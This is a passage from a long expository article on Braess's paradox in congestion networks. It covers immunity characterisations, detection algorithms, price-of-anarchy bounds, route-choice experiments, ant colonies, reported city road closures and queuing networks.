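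To prove that this always happens, suppose that some server A is slower after an improvement. It must have more users than before, so some other server B must have fewer. Users could now move from A to B but do not, so A is no slower than B. B has fewer users than before, so it is no slower than it was. Before the improvement, users could have moved from B to A but did not, so B was no slower than A. A is therefore no slower than it was before the improvement, which contradicts the assumption. The swapping property guarantees that a suitable B exists for every matroid, including those whose choices are less uniform than pairs of servers.

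The result holds however the groups' choices overlap. Fujishige and colleagues also proved a converse for the strong paradox. If there are at least two groups, and at least one group's choices do not form a matroid, then some overlap between the groups, with suitable costs and demands, produces a strong paradox. Whenever the swapping property fails, one can set the costs so that the group has to use either a resource *a* or two others, *b* and *c*, together, just as the town's drivers in the triangle choose between the direct road and the two roads through the village. A second group that cannot avoid *b* then has the same role as the villagers.

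### When the pattern of sharing is fixed

That converse assumes the mathematician can choose who shares what with whom. In practice the overlap is usually given, and many systems that are not matroids are immune with the overlap they have, such as series-parallel networks with one origin and one destination. Fujishige and colleagues left open which systems are immune when the pattern of sharing is fixed. Chen, Wang and Yu (2026) answered that question in *A Combinatorial Characterization of Immunity to the Strong Braess Paradox*.

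Their simplest example has a single group whose members use either *a* and *b* together or *c* alone, written {*ab*, *c*}. The two options differ in size, so they are not the bases of a matroid. But they amount to two parallel routes, one made up of two roads, and the system is immune to the paradox. Improving *a* may draw people to *ab* and slow down *b*, but everyone who uses the slower *b* also benefits from the improved *a*.

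The network is no longer immune once other people have to use *a* or *b* alone. Suppose there are three groups of one unit each. The first chooses between *ab* and *c*, the second must use *a*, and the third must use *b*. *a* and *b* each have a cost of 2 plus their own load, and *c* has a cost of 6.5 plus its load. In equilibrium, half of the first group chooses *ab*. If the constant in the cost of *a* falls from 2 to 1.1, that share rises to 80 percent, and the third group's cost rises from 3.5 to 3.8.

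| Group | Available choices | Cost before | Cost after *a* improves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *a* and *b* together, or *c* | 7 | 6.7 |
| 2 | *a* only | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| 3 | *b* only | 3.5 | 3.8 |

The third group is worse off because members of the first have crowded onto *b*. This is a strong paradox, even though the total cost for the three groups falls from 14 to 13.4. With several groups, then, the strong paradox guarantees only that some group is worse off. The total can also rise, and one captive group is enough to make this possible. In the triangle of roads, which is the same system without the second group, the improvement raised the total by a third.

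Chen and colleagues test for immunity with a finite number of checks. They call a set of strategies a menu if the strategies could tie for the lowest cost under some positive costs. When users split among the strategies in a menu, the loads on the resources must satisfy certain linear equations. For each menu, the test sets as many loads as possible to zero, in every possible way, and solves for the rest. If a load comes out negative for even one menu and one choice of zeros, the system is not immune.

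In Braess's network, the menu consists of all three routes. If one unit of traffic puts no load on either narrow road, each wide road must have a load of 1 and the new road a load of −1. This is the impossible trip described earlier, which follows both wide roads and crosses the new road backwards.

A negative load matters because it means that improving a resource can raise the equilibrium cost. When the constant cost of one resource falls slightly, the users' equilibrium cost falls at a rate that is a weighted average of that resource's loads in all these solutions, with weights determined by the slopes of the cost functions. If one of the loads is negative, some choice of slopes gives that solution nearly all the weight, which makes the rate negative. With Braess's slopes and six cars, the rate for the new road is −9/13, so each minute taken off its constant of 10 adds about 0.7 minutes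 to everyone's trip. Removing all ten would make the trip almost 99 minutes instead of 92.

Chen and colleagues proved that the paradox can be produced in every system that is not immune by lowering the constant cost of a single resource while keeping it above zero. This works even with linear costs and one unit of demand per group, so the paradox does not depend on oddly shaped cost functions or on several changes at once. If no such single reduction ever hurts anyone in a system, no other cost reduction or fall in demand will either.

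When there are several groups of users, a further check is needed. Within each cluster of linked resources, an extra user from any group must add load in the same proportions as an extra user from any other group. The three groups in the table fail this check. An extra user from the first group adds load either to both *a* and *b* or only to *c*, while an extra user from the second adds load only to *a*.

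For a single group, the checks amount to excluding two patterns, the first of which is Braess's network. The second cannot arise in a network of one-way streets that has no circular trips and leaves every route open, but it can arise when users' choices are more general. In one example, users choose among *ad*, *bce*, *bde* and *cde*, and lowering the constant cost of *e* raises every user's cost from 57 to 57.5.

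Examining all the strategies together is not enough. The family *abcd*, *aef*, *bef*, *cef* and *def* passes the test when all five have equal costs, but if *bef* costs slightly more than the other four, those four fail on their own. A system can therefore look safe only because it includes a strategy that nobody would use at the costs that produce the paradox.

In road networks with one origin and one destination, the strong paradox is impossible if the layout is series-parallel. The weak paradox is impossible only in layouts that Chen and colleagues call chain-parallel, where the trip is a sequence of stages, each with a choice between parallel roads. The example of two beaches on two successive days has this layout.

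### Testing a network by computer

For two-way roads with one origin and one destination, a network can be tested for immunity to the paradox in time proportional to its size. The test discards the roads that lie on no route, then checks whether the rest is series-parallel. For several origins, Chen and colleagues derived tests in 2016 that run in polynomial time. These work for two-way roads, and for one-way roads if the network can be drawn without crossings.

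Networks with one-way streets are harder to test because determining whether a street lies on any route that visits no junction twice is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case quickly. A test therefore cannot begin by removing the streets that lie on no such route. Cenciarelli, Gorla and Salvo instead search directly for a copy of Braess's network that connects properly to the origin and the destination. Their algorithm takes on the order of *nm*² steps in the worst case for a network with *n* junctions and *m* streets. A later algorithm by Matsubayashi and Saito takes on the order of *m*² steps, or *km*² for *k* pairs of origins and destinations.

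Fiorenza, Gorla and Salvo (2026), in *A Decremental Algorithm for Checking the Possibility of Braess Paradox*, extended the method to networks that lose roads one after another. Closing a road can make a vulnerable network immune but never the reverse, so the algorithm can stop once the network is immune. Until then, it examines one loop of streets at a time, and either finds a copy of Braess's network or identifies a useless street, which it can delete for good because the street stays useless when others close. Over a long series of closures, the average work per closure grows only in proportion to the number of roads. A companion paper by the same authors handles roads that open one by one, with the same average work per opening.

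When choices are arbitrary sets of resources, nobody has yet found a fast test for immunity, and it is not known whether one exists. The criterion of Chen and colleagues may require checking exponentially many menus. But if a system is not immune, there is always a short proof, consisting of one menu and one negative load, that a computer can verify quickly.

These tests determine only whether some costs and demands would produce the paradox. Deciding which roads to close when the costs and demands are known is a separate, NP-hard problem.

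## How large and how common the loss is

The layout of even two adjacent city blocks allows the paradox, so planners need to know how much harm a new road could do. If the travel time on every road is a linear function of its traffic, an improvement can raise total travel time by at most a third. Roughgarden and Tardos (2001), in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?*, proved that the price of anarchy in such networks never exceeds 4/3, whatever their layout and however many origins and destinations they have. An improvement can multiply total travel time by at most the price of anarchy of the improved network, so the same limit applies to Braess's paradox.

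### The 4/3 limit

The proof compares the equilibrium with a pattern that has half as much traffic on every road. Suppose a road takes *ax* + *b* minutes when *x* cars use it, where neither *a* nor *b* is negative. The cars then spend *ax*² + *bx* minutes on it in total. A small increase in traffic adds about 2*ax* + *b* minutes to that total per extra car, including the delay to the other cars.

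With only *x*/2 cars on the road, an extra car adds 2*a*(*x*/2) + *b*, or *ax* + *b*, to the total travel time. This equals the time each driver spends on the road at equilibrium. At equilibrium, all used routes take equal time and no other route is faster. At half the traffic, an extra car therefore adds the same amount to the total on every used route, and at least as much on any other. Moving a car can't reduce the total, so the halved pattern is the best way to carry half the demand.

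Halving the traffic on every road cuts *ax*² to a quarter and *bx* to a half, so the total travel time is still at least a quarter of the equilibrium total. A planner then adds back the other half of the drivers and may reroute everyone. Each added driver raises the total by at least the time of one equilibrium trip, because each extra car adds more delay as traffic grows. Half the drivers therefore add at least half of the equilibrium total. The best pattern takes at least ¼ + ½ = ¾ of the equilibrium total, so the price of anarchy is at most 4/3.

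The textbook version of Braess's network reaches this limit. One unit of traffic travels on narrow roads that take time *x* when *x* units use them, wide roads that always take 1, and a new road that takes no time. Everyone takes the shortcut, for a total travel time of 2. Half of this traffic on the same route would have a total travel time of ½ · (½ + ½) = ½, exactly a quarter of 2, and the other half adds exactly 1. The best total is therefore 1½, the same as before the new road opened. With Braess's original numbers, the increase is never more than 23 percent.

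### Steeper delays

Traffic on many roads hardly slows down until the road is nearly full, and then slows down a great deal. Suppose the narrow roads in the textbook example take no time while at most half the traffic uses them, and that their travel time then climbs to 1 when all of it does. Without the new road, the traffic splits evenly and each trip takes 1. Once the new road opens, everyone takes the shortcut, which uses both narrow roads, and each trip takes 2, twice as long as before.

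Lu and Miller cite a proof that adding a single road can never do worse than this, however steeply delays rise with traffic. Adding several roads together can do worse. Roughgarden's *Selfish Routing* shows that removing roads from a network with *n* junctions can cut the equilibrium travel time by a factor of *n*/2, but no more.

With eight junctions the factor is 4. The network has a start, a destination, three early junctions (E1 to E3) and three late ones (L1 to L3). Three units of traffic cross it.

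| Roads | Travel time |
|---|---|
| Narrow: start to E1, E2, E3 | 0 with up to ¾ of a unit of traffic; 3, 2 and 1 with a full unit |
| Narrow: L1, L2, L3 to destination | 0 with up to ¾ of a unit of traffic; 1, 2 and 3 with a full unit |
| Wide: E1 to destination, E2 to L1, E3 to L2, start to L3 | always 1 |
| New: E1 to L1, E2 to L2, E3 to L3 | always 0 |

Without the new roads there are four routes, each with one wide road. Three quarters of a unit take each route, the narrow roads stay clear, and every trip takes 1. The new roads let drivers avoid the wide roads. One unit then goes through each pair, E1 and L1, E2 and L2, or E3 and L3, and every trip takes 4. Each old route now also takes 4, so nobody gains by switching back.

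The price of anarchy has no upper limit when delays can be arbitrarily steep, but Roughgarden and Tardos found another limit that holds whenever delays never fall as traffic increases. The total travel time at equilibrium is never higher than the lowest total a planner could achieve by assigning every route for twice as much traffic on the same roads.

### Choosing which roads to close

Closing roads can help so much that a method for finding the right ones would be useful. A network with 100 roads has 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets of closures, too many to check one by one. *Braess's Paradox in Expanders*, by Chung, Young and Zhao, reports that no fast method can always find even a nearly optimal set, unless P = NP (that is, unless every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly can also be solved quickly). For linear travel times, no fast method can guarantee a result within a factor smaller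 than 4/3 of the best one. For general travel times, the factor is *n*/2.

These factors are the same as the limits on the paradox itself. Leaving every road open gives a result within a factor of 4/3 of the best choice when travel times are linear, and within a factor of *n*/2 otherwise. No fast method can therefore promise a better result. Roughgarden and Tardos add that even the worst possible form of the paradox is hard to detect.

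This concerns the hardest possible cases. A planner may well find good road closures for a particular city by trial and error, but has no general guarantee that they are the best.

### How often a new road does harm

Steinberg and Zangwill (1983) concluded in *The Prevalence of Braess' Paradox* that the paradox is "about as likely to occur as not occur". They derived this from a necessary and sufficient condition for the paradox in a general network, not from a survey of actual roads. Nagurney and Nagurney note that the condition applies when the travel time on each road is a linear function of the traffic on that road alone.

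The even-odds result also assumes that the routes drivers use before a road closes are still in use afterward, which Verbree and Cherukuri call a limiting assumption. It makes the algebra manageable because travel times are then equal across the same routes in both cases. In a large network, a closure can easily leave some other route unused, and the assumption then fails. The even odds are best read as a warning that harmful roads need not be rare. They are far too loosely defined to give the probability that a particular project will do harm.

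### Large random networks

Valiant and Roughgarden proved in 2006 that the paradox is likely in a natural model of a large random network. In their model, each pair of junctions has a road between them with the same probability, independently of the other pairs, and the two constants in each road's linear travel time are also random. As the number of junctions grows, the probability approaches 1 that there is some level of traffic at which closing some set of roads would shorten everyone's trip by a constant factor.

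Their proof needs a very dense network, in which the number of roads at each junction grows faster than the square root of the number of junctions. With a million junctions, this means more than a thousand roads at each. Fan Chung and Stephen Young then extended the result to much sparser random networks, where the number of roads at each junction only has to exceed a multiple of the logarithm of the number of junctions. For a million junctions, that logarithm is about 14.

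Chung and Young, with Wenbo Zhao, extended the result to networks whose layout need not be random, though the travel times still are. The network can be any sufficiently good expander, which roughly means that every group of junctions, unless it is already very large, has many neighbours outside the group. The origin and destination must have nearly the same number of roads, and a fair share of roads must take almost no time when empty. Travel times may curve upwards with traffic instead of being linear. As before, the paradox "occurs" if, at some level of demand, closing some set of roads would make travel faster.

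In all these proofs, the large network contains a giant copy of Braess's network. Drivers have so many roads to choose from in the middle that traffic spreads thinly and crossing takes almost no time, as on the free new road in the textbook example. Nearly all the delay is on the first and last roads of each trip, where drivers crowd onto the roads that are quick when empty.

To shorten travel times, a planner picks out two groups of junctions. The first group has wide roads from the origin and narrow roads to the destination, and the second has the reverse. She closes every road that connects these groups to each other or to the remaining junctions. Drivers who enter either group must then use one wide and one narrow road, as they did before Braess's new road opened.

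If each of the two groups contains a tenth of the junctions in a random network, the planner closes about a third of all roads. Chung and colleagues call the paradox "anything but rare". They proved that it is common for a network to work better, at a well-chosen level of traffic, without a large part of its roads. Their theorem does not give the probability that a given new road will slow anyone down.

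It also fits some networks better than others. Chung and colleagues list the internet and power grids among the real networks that resemble expanders, but city streets do not resemble them. In a street grid, a block of 10 by 10 junctions has 40 neighbours just outside it, and a block of 100 by 100 has 400, so the ratio of neighbours to members falls from 40 percent to 4 percent. In an expander, that ratio would have to stay above some fixed level.

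### Street grids

Lu and Miller counted exactly how many new roads could lengthen trips in a uniform one-way grid. In their deterministic model, every street takes *ax* + *b* minutes and all traffic goes from one corner to the opposite one. They considered every possible new road between two junctions that no street already joins, and counted it if it lengthened trips for some choice of *b* and of the new road's own travel time.

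Their test treats each street as a resistor, with a current flowing from the origin to the destination. The voltage falls along every street, and it falls most where traffic is heaviest. A new road can do harm exactly when it takes drivers to a junction that is fewer blocks from the destination but has a higher voltage than the junction they left.

Drivers take such a road because it saves them blocks, each of which takes at least *b* minutes. Because voltage rises along the road, it also moves them against the direction in which traffic would have to shift to relieve congestion. As long as no old street has emptied, the increase in total travel time equals the traffic on the new road times the rise in voltage along it. Once a street empties, this product is only an upper limit on the increase.

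A harmful road has to run forward in one direction and backward in the other. If everyone is heading north-east, for example, it might run several blocks east and one block south. Lu and Miller counted the roads that meet this condition in every grid of up to 100 by 100 blocks. Their share of all possible roads is highest in grids about twice as long as they are wide, peaking at 4.1 percent in a 52 by 100 grid, and is 1.5 percent in the 100 by 100 grid. About half of all possible roads lead away from the destination and would stay empty, so even in the worst grid only about 8 percent of the roads that lead towards the destination can be harmful.

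These shares are high estimates, because they count a road as harmful if any values of the constants make it so. However, they cover only one added road at a time, and adding two roads together might lengthen trips in a grid where no single addition would. In a square grid, one new road can lengthen trips by at most about 21 percent, less than the increase of a third that the general limit of 4/3 allows. The maximum approaches a third only in very long, thin grids. Lu and Miller do not know whether any grid reaches these limits, but they proved that the most damaging new road always takes no time to travel.

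### Additions that are safe

Yannis Korilis, Aurel Lazar and Ariel Orda looked for ways to add capacity to computer networks without risking the paradox. They considered networks with a limited number of users, each of whom controls a noticeable share of the traffic. They recommended either spreading new capacity across the whole network or concentrating it on direct connections between the source and the destination.

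Spreading added capacity proportionally across all roads never lengthens trips in a network with one origin and one destination. If engineers double the capacity of every road, each road takes as long with *x* cars as it used to take with *x*/2. The new equilibrium trip time is therefore the same as the old network's at half the demand, which is never longer than at full demand. Doubling the capacity of all five roads in Braess's network cuts the six cars' trip time from 92 minutes to 73.

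Roughgarden gives a stronger result for computer links whose delay is 1 divided by their spare capacity. Doubling every link's capacity makes the users' total delay at equilibrium no higher than the best central routing could have achieved with the original capacities.

Lu and Miller proved that direct connections are safe in road networks too. Nagurney and Nagurney report a more general rule, which Stella Dafermos and Anna Nagurney proved in 1984. A new route that shares no road with any other route never causes the paradox, even if traffic on one road slows drivers on another. When there are several groups of drivers, the rule protects only those who get the new route. In the earlier example of drivers who switched to a railway, replacing the railway with a free private road could do the same damage.

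Two other rules depend on the travel times. On Lu and Miller's grids, a new road that runs forward in one direction and doesn't run backward in the other is always safe. And if the time on every road, including the new one, is proportional to its traffic, with no fixed part, no new road can do harm. The sum of areas that the equilibrium minimises is then half the total travel time, so drivers who follow their own interests also minimise the total.

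### Motorways and minor roads

Moreira and Zverovich asked whether sorting roads into classes makes the paradox less likely. They kept Braess's four junctions and gave each road a class, from 1 for motorways to higher numbers for lesser roads. Each step down in class multiplies the road's travel time when empty by *k* and its sensitivity to traffic by *l*. In the main case, *k* and *l* are both greater than 1, so a lesser road takes longer to travel when empty and slows more as traffic grows.

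This works against the paradox, since roads that clog easily are then slow even when empty. If *k* equals *l*, these two handicaps always increase together, and Moreira and Zverovich proved that the paradox cannot occur at any demand. It is also impossible if the slowest class of road takes at most twice as long as the fastest when empty. The shortcut replaces one wide road with the new road and a narrow one, and under this condition two roads are never quicker than one. With four classes, the condition is met if each class is at most 26 percent slower than the next faster one.

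The paradox can still occur outside these cases. To see how often, Moreira and Zverovich drew *k*, *l* and the five classes at random, ten million times for each of many combinations of distributions, and counted the networks that had the paradox at some demand. The share was always below 3 percent, and with one type of distribution it was between 0.16 and 0.50 percent. An earlier study by Zverovich, on Braess's network without classes, found 6 percent with the same type of distribution and up to 14 percent with others.

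Moreira and Zverovich warn that these figures do not estimate how common the paradox is on real roads. The figures depend heavily on the assumed distributions, and the low values result largely from assuming that slow roads are also the most sensitive to extra traffic. Real travel times depend on a road's length as well as its class. A long motorway around a city can take more time when empty than a short street through the centre, but slow down far less as traffic increases. A new link that lets drivers avoid the motorway by using two such streets would recreate Braess's original example.

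## Route-choice experiments and evidence from city streets

A laboratory is the easiest place to test whether people behave as Braess's model predicts, because an experimenter can fix the travel times and the number of drivers exactly. In a typical experiment, students at separate computers each pick a route through a small network. They can't talk to each other, they earn more when their trip costs less, and they play the same network dozens of times.

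### Students on small networks

Gisches and Rapoport (2010), in *Degrading network capacity may improve performance*, work through a simple version with 18 players and two routes, each made up of a narrow road and a wide road. A narrow road costs each player on it 10 points times the number of players using it, a wide road always costs 210, and a new road linking the two narrow ones is free. Without the new road, nine players take each route and each pays 90 + 210 = 300. With it, all 18 use both narrow roads and each pays 180 + 180 = 360.

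A narrow road costs only 180 even with all 18 players on it, so it always costs less than a wide one. The shortcut is therefore the best choice whatever the others do, just as drawing heavily was for the neighbours with pumps. In Braess's own example, the shortcut is not always the best choice, because a narrow road with all six cars on it is slower than a wide one.

Rapoport, Kugler, Dugar and Gisches tested this kind of network in an experiment published in 2009. Some groups played 40 rounds without the new road and then 40 with it, and others did the reverse. The order made no difference to the routes they chose. On average, players moved slowly towards the predicted outcome, in which everyone takes the shortcut, but traffic kept fluctuating from round to round. Anyone who compared 180 with 210 could have found the best route at once, so the players probably learned from their earnings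 instead of calculating.

Rapoport, Mak and Zwick (2006) found strong support for the paradox with groups of 10, 20 and 40 players. Gisches and Rapoport describe the support as significant but weaker in several other experiments, including the second experiment of the 2009 study and the one in Morgan, Orzen and Sefton's *Network architecture and traffic flows* (2009). On that paper's Braess networks, players' adjustments to the improvement lowered their payoffs, as the theory predicts. On networks of another type, the adjustments only undermined the initial gain. Total traffic on each route was close to equilibrium, with some systematic deviations.

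### What players know about each other

Gisches and Rapoport wanted to test a network in which the best route was less obvious, and to find out whether it matters what players learn about each other. They divided 180 University of Arizona students into ten groups of 18. Their network had four separate routes, each with a wide road that always cost 130 points and a narrow road whose cost rose with traffic. On two of the routes, the narrow road cost each user 20 points for every player on it, and on the other two it cost 10. Two free links created two shortcuts, each using a pair of narrow roads with the same rate. In equilibrium, the links raise everybody's cost from 190 points to 240.

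Each group played 60 rounds with the links and then 60 without them, so no player could have learned to avoid the shortcuts from earlier rounds on the better network. Players received 290 points per round minus their travel cost, so equilibrium earnings were 50 points with the links and 100 without. The experimenters paid them for 12 randomly chosen rounds, at a dollar per 60 points. Players earned $15.57 on average, plus $5 for showing up.

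After each round, players in five groups saw how many people had used each road and what players on each route had earned. Players in the other five groups saw only how many people had taken their own route and what they had earned themselves. The table gives the averages for the last ten rounds on each network.

| | Predicted | Players saw everyone's results | Players saw only their own |
|---|---|---|---|
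| Players on a shortcut, out of 18 | 18 | 15.8 | 14.9 |
| Earnings per round with the links | 50 | 54.4 | 55.4 |
| Earnings per round without the links | 100 | 90.6 | 95.2 |

In the first round, about half the players in the fully informed groups took a shortcut. By the last round, on average, between 15 and 16 of the 18 players in each group did. In the last ten rounds, 43 of the 90 fully informed players never took an old route and another 17 did so only once or twice, so the remaining 30 made most of the old-route choices.

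Without the links, the groups spread over the four routes almost as predicted within a few rounds. Their earnings still fell short of 100 because the numbers on each route varied from round to round. If every player had picked a route at random with the equilibrium probabilities, average earnings would have been about 87, so the groups coordinated a little better than that.

In the last ten rounds, the links raised the average travel cost by 18 percent in the fully informed groups and 20 percent in the others, compared with a predicted 26 percent. The drop in earnings looks much larger because the experimenters subtracted the travel cost from a fixed reward, which they set so that adding the links would halve predicted earnings.

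Over all 60 rounds with the links, players who saw only their own results earned 11 percent more than fully informed players because they were slower to move onto the shortcuts. By the last ten rounds, the gap had shrunk to one point. In theory, if a game goes on indefinitely, players who see everyone's choices can keep each other off the shortcuts by threatening to punish anyone who takes one. The fully informed groups never managed this, and Gisches and Rapoport suggest that they were too large or played too few rounds.

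In a session that Gisches and Rapoport call typical, one player never changed route on either network, while four others switched on almost every round. The group as a whole came close to a Nash equilibrium, although many of its members never settled on a route. A simple learning rule, in which players become more likely to repeat routes that have paid well, reproduces the average choices.

Romano, Mosso and Merlone (2016), in *The Role of Incomplete Information and Others' Choice in Reducing Traffic*, looked for ways to weaken the effect. Their 260 students in Turin believed they were playing in groups of eight, but a computer supplied the other seven players' choices. They played eight rounds without the new road and eight with it, and good scores improved their chances in a lottery for a kilogram of chocolate. The simulated players all stayed off the new road for some students, and chose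 as people had in earlier experiments for others.

Students could cooperate by staying off the new shortcut. They did so more often when the experiment made it harder to compare themselves with others, and less often when the simulated players cooperated. Their incentives alone could explain the second finding, because the shortcut saves a player more time when the others stay off it. If the seven others split four and three over the old routes, the shortcut takes the eighth player 28 minutes and an old route at least 40. If all seven take the shortcut, it takes the eighth player 49 minutes and an old route 52. Romano and colleagues call their study a pilot. It had about 32 students in each condition, but they had calculated that they needed about 220.

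The loss can be larger if some roads get cheaper as more people use them, for instance because the users share a fixed cost. In *The Braess Paradox and coordination failure in directed networks with mixed externalities*, players faced a network with both crowding and cost-sharing. Before the experimenters added a link, nine of ten sessions reached the equilibrium best for the group. Afterwards many players switched to the new route, and the average travel cost rose by 37 percent. This exceeds the limit of a third for linear travel times, which assumes that no road gets cheaper with use.

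### Ants moving to a new nest

Colonies of the Indian ant *Diacamma indicum* move to a new nest by tandem running, in which a leader guides one nestmate there and then walks back alone to fetch another. Traffic therefore runs in both directions, and ants that meet on a narrow path delay each other. In *Braess's paradox in tandem-running ants*, Bairagya, Chakraborti and colleagues (2026) first used a game-theory model of two ants walking in opposite directions to show that the paradox can occur in two-way traffic.

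Suppose two ants are making the same trip. A narrow stretch takes 10 seconds and a longer, wide one takes 22, but sharing a narrow stretch delays each ant by another 10 seconds on average. Without a bridge, each of the two routes has one narrow and one wide stretch, and ants that choose between the routes at random take 37 seconds on average. If a bridge lets them combine the two narrow stretches, both ants do so and take 40 seconds. An ant that went back to an old route would take 42.

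Bairagya and colleagues built steel paths with narrow stretches about 20 centimetres long and wide ones about 48 centimetres long. They chose these lengths by trial and error, looking for a layout where colonies moved faster over the mixed routes than over narrow stretches alone, and faster over narrow stretches than over wide ones. To start a move, they took the roof off the old nest and shone a light on it. Eight colonies, averaging 94 adult females, moved without the bridge, and eight others, averaging 98, moved with it.

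Moving time per ant was significantly longer in the colonies that had the bridge. Without the bridge, leaders split evenly between the two routes, and with it they mostly took the two narrow stretches. The researchers had picked lengths for which a move using only narrow stretches is slower than a mixed one, so the slowdown was likely once the leaders preferred the narrow stretches. The main finding is that they did prefer them, even though a slow move exposes the whole colony to danger.

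The ants seem to choose paths for different reasons than Braess's drivers do. In the researchers' fitted model, a leader wanders at random until she reaches her destination. On each later trip she reuses the path she found with probability 0.69, and otherwise wanders again. A random wanderer completes a 20-centimetre stretch before a 48-centimetre one about 71 percent of the time, so she finds the way over two narrow stretches on about half her searches. The simulated choices were statistically indistinguishable from the real ones, even though simulated leaders ignore crowding.

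Drivers in Braess's network stay on the shortcut because no other route is faster, whereas the simulated ants would stay even if one were. Bairagya and colleagues conclude that the paradox can arise in a highly cooperative group without selfish individuals. Their experiment supports the claim about the outcome, since an optional bridge slowed the colonies. But a difference in moving time between colonies doesn't show that the leaders were in equilibrium, which would require that no leader could have arrived sooner by avoiding the bridge.

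### Four famous cases

Writers on the paradox often cite cases from New York, Stuttgart and Seoul in which traffic reportedly improved after a city closed a road. Nagurney and Nagurney collect four of these cases and note that many such stories come from the popular press.

The best-known case is 42nd Street in Manhattan, which New York's transportation commissioner closed for Earth Day in April 1990. People expected a historic traffic jam, but traffic flowed better than usual, according to an article by Gina Kolata in *The New York Times* that December. The article covers only one day, a Sunday, and warnings of gridlock may have kept drivers away, so that day is a poor comparison with an ordinary working day. Gisches and Rapoport write only that the article "hinted" at the effect.

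The Stuttgart story goes back to Walter Knödel, whose seminar prompted Braess's work. In 1970, Murchland reported Knödel's remark that major road improvements in the city centre had not brought the expected benefits. Nagurney and Nagurney repeat a different version from a 1990 paper by Joel Cohen and Frank Kelly, which also cites Knödel. In that version, congestion got worse after the city added a street, and traffic improved only after the city closed it again. This is a much stronger claim than Murchland's, since road improvements can fall short of expectations without making traffic worse. Later writers repeat both accounts without giving traffic counts or travel times.

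In Seoul, the authorities closed one of three main tunnels for maintenance in 1999, and traffic reportedly improved. Encouraged by this, planners replaced the Cheonggyecheon motorway into the centre with a park, and traffic reportedly improved again. Nagurney and Nagurney take this account from a 2006 article by the journalist John Vidal, so it too is a press report. The demolition was also part of a larger change to the city centre, so it is hard to attribute any improvement to drivers' choice of routes.

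In 2009, New York closed part of Broadway in midtown Manhattan to cars and made it a pedestrian plaza, which later became permanent. Citing a 2010 newspaper report by Michael Grynbaum, Nagurney and Nagurney write that traffic improved "in parts", a more modest claim than the others. Simpler junctions could explain some of the improvement. Broadway crosses Manhattan's avenues at an angle, so closing it simplifies several awkward junctions, and traffic could speed up there even if drivers who had not used Broadway kept to their usual routes.

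### Trips that disappear

Braess's model assumes a fixed number of trips. When a real road closes, some people stop driving, take the train, or travel at another hour, and the remaining traffic may speed up for that reason alone. *Braess's paradox and generated traffic*, a post from the transport consultancy Veitch Lister, bluntly argues that people drive more when driving gets cheaper and find alternatives when it gets more expensive. On this view, economics explains disappearing traffic well enough, and the paradox is only a textbook example.

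Suppose 100 cars an hour from the west and 100 from the east share a main street, where each trip takes a tenth of a minute for every car using the street, or 20 minutes. If the city closes the only road from the west and the western drivers take the train instead, the eastern drivers' trips fall to 10 minutes. Measured travel times on the main street would halve, but only because half the drivers had left. The measurements would exclude the western drivers, who may be much worse off.

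At least where all drivers share one origin and one destination, the two explanations predict opposite changes in the number of trips. If closing a road undoes Braess's effect, everyone's trip takes less time, which attracts more traffic. This is the reverse of Levinson's result, in which a harmful new road reduced the number of trips. If the closure instead drives people away, traffic falls.

*The Price of Anarchy* (2008), a post on the web forum MetaFilter, quotes an often-repeated remark, evidently about the tunnel closure in Seoul: "Bizarrely, we found that car volumes dropped." The speaker calls this a case of Braess's paradox, but it is the rival explanation that predicts a drop in car volumes. The drop doesn't settle the matter, since the cars may have moved to streets where nobody was counting them.

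To tell the two apart, a city would have to count trips across the whole affected area, including trips by train or at other hours, and time them door to door on comparable days before and after the closure. Nagurney and Nagurney acknowledge that it is hard to control demand and measure travel times on real roads.

### Models of real cities

A computer model avoids this difficulty because the modeller sets the number of trips. In 1981, Fisk and Pallottino found examples of the paradox in a model of Winnipeg's road network. The title of their paper includes the phrase "empirical evidence", but only the network came from a real city. They calculated drivers' responses to a change rather than observing them.

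In the best-known study of this kind, *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks* (2007), Youn, Gastner and Jeong modeled the principal roads of Boston, London and New York, with the travel time on each road depending on its traffic. They calculated both the equilibrium and the social optimum. In the Boston model, all the traffic went from Harvard Square to Boston Common, and they varied its volume. They then looked for roads whose closure would reduce the delay at equilibrium.

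The table shows the size of each network, the largest losses, and the number of helpful closures. The losses come from *Counterintuitive physics may help everyone drive home quicker*, a news article about the study, and the closure counts come from D Magazine. Each closure helps when no other road is closed.

| City | Road links in the model | Largest excess of equilibrium travel time over the optimum | Roads whose closure would help |
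|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 246 | 30% | 6 |
| London | 217 | 24% | 7 |
| New York | 319 | 28% | 12 |

The losses in the table are maximums, but Scientific American's *Removing Roads and Traffic Lights Speeds Urban Travel* described the Boston figure as what selfish drivers "typically" waste. According to *The Price of Anarchy in Routing Games* (2019), the price of anarchy in all three cities is 1 in light traffic, rises and falls at intermediate levels, and returns to 1 in heavy traffic. Later mathematical work showed that efficiency at both extremes is to be expected in a wide class of networks. Similarly, the new road in Braess's own network does harm only at intermediate demand.

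The 30 percent is the gap between the equilibrium and a plan that assigns every driver a route, so it doesn't measure the harm done by the six Boston roads. Closing a road can't save more time than such a plan, so even where the gap is widest, a closure could save at most 23 percent of the travel time.

Youn, Gastner and Jeong concluded that the paradox is "more than academic curiosity". Their results address part of the objection about disappearing trips, since closing the right road helps even when no trip disappears. But their model assumes drivers have settled into an equilibrium on the main roads and leaves out the many other journeys that share those roads. With several origins and destinations, a closure can help one group and hurt another. The six Boston roads include parts of Charles Street and Main Street, and drivers who live or work there might face a longer trip if the city closed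 them to speed up the journey from Harvard Square.

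## Computer queues, hanging springs and power grids

Traffic on city streets is hard to compare before and after a road change because some people give up their trips. Computer networks and power lines are easier to study because engineers know how much they carry. Researchers have found Braess's paradox in models of both, and also in a weight hanging from springs and string, which involves no human choices.

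### Jobs waiting in line

*A paradox of congestion in a queuing network* (Cohen and Kelly, 1990) gave what appears to be the first example with queues. Jobs, such as data packets, arrive at random and cross a network shaped like Braess's. Each of the two original routes has one server, where jobs wait their turn, and one slow stage that takes 2 units of time however many jobs pass through it. The server comes first on one route and last on the other.

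The servers act like Braess's narrow roads. If *x* jobs arrive per unit of time at a server that can handle *φ*, each job spends an average of 1/(*φ* − *x*) units of time there, including the wait. With *φ* = 3, the average is half a unit when *x* = 1 and one unit when *x* = 2, and it grows without limit as *x* approaches 3.

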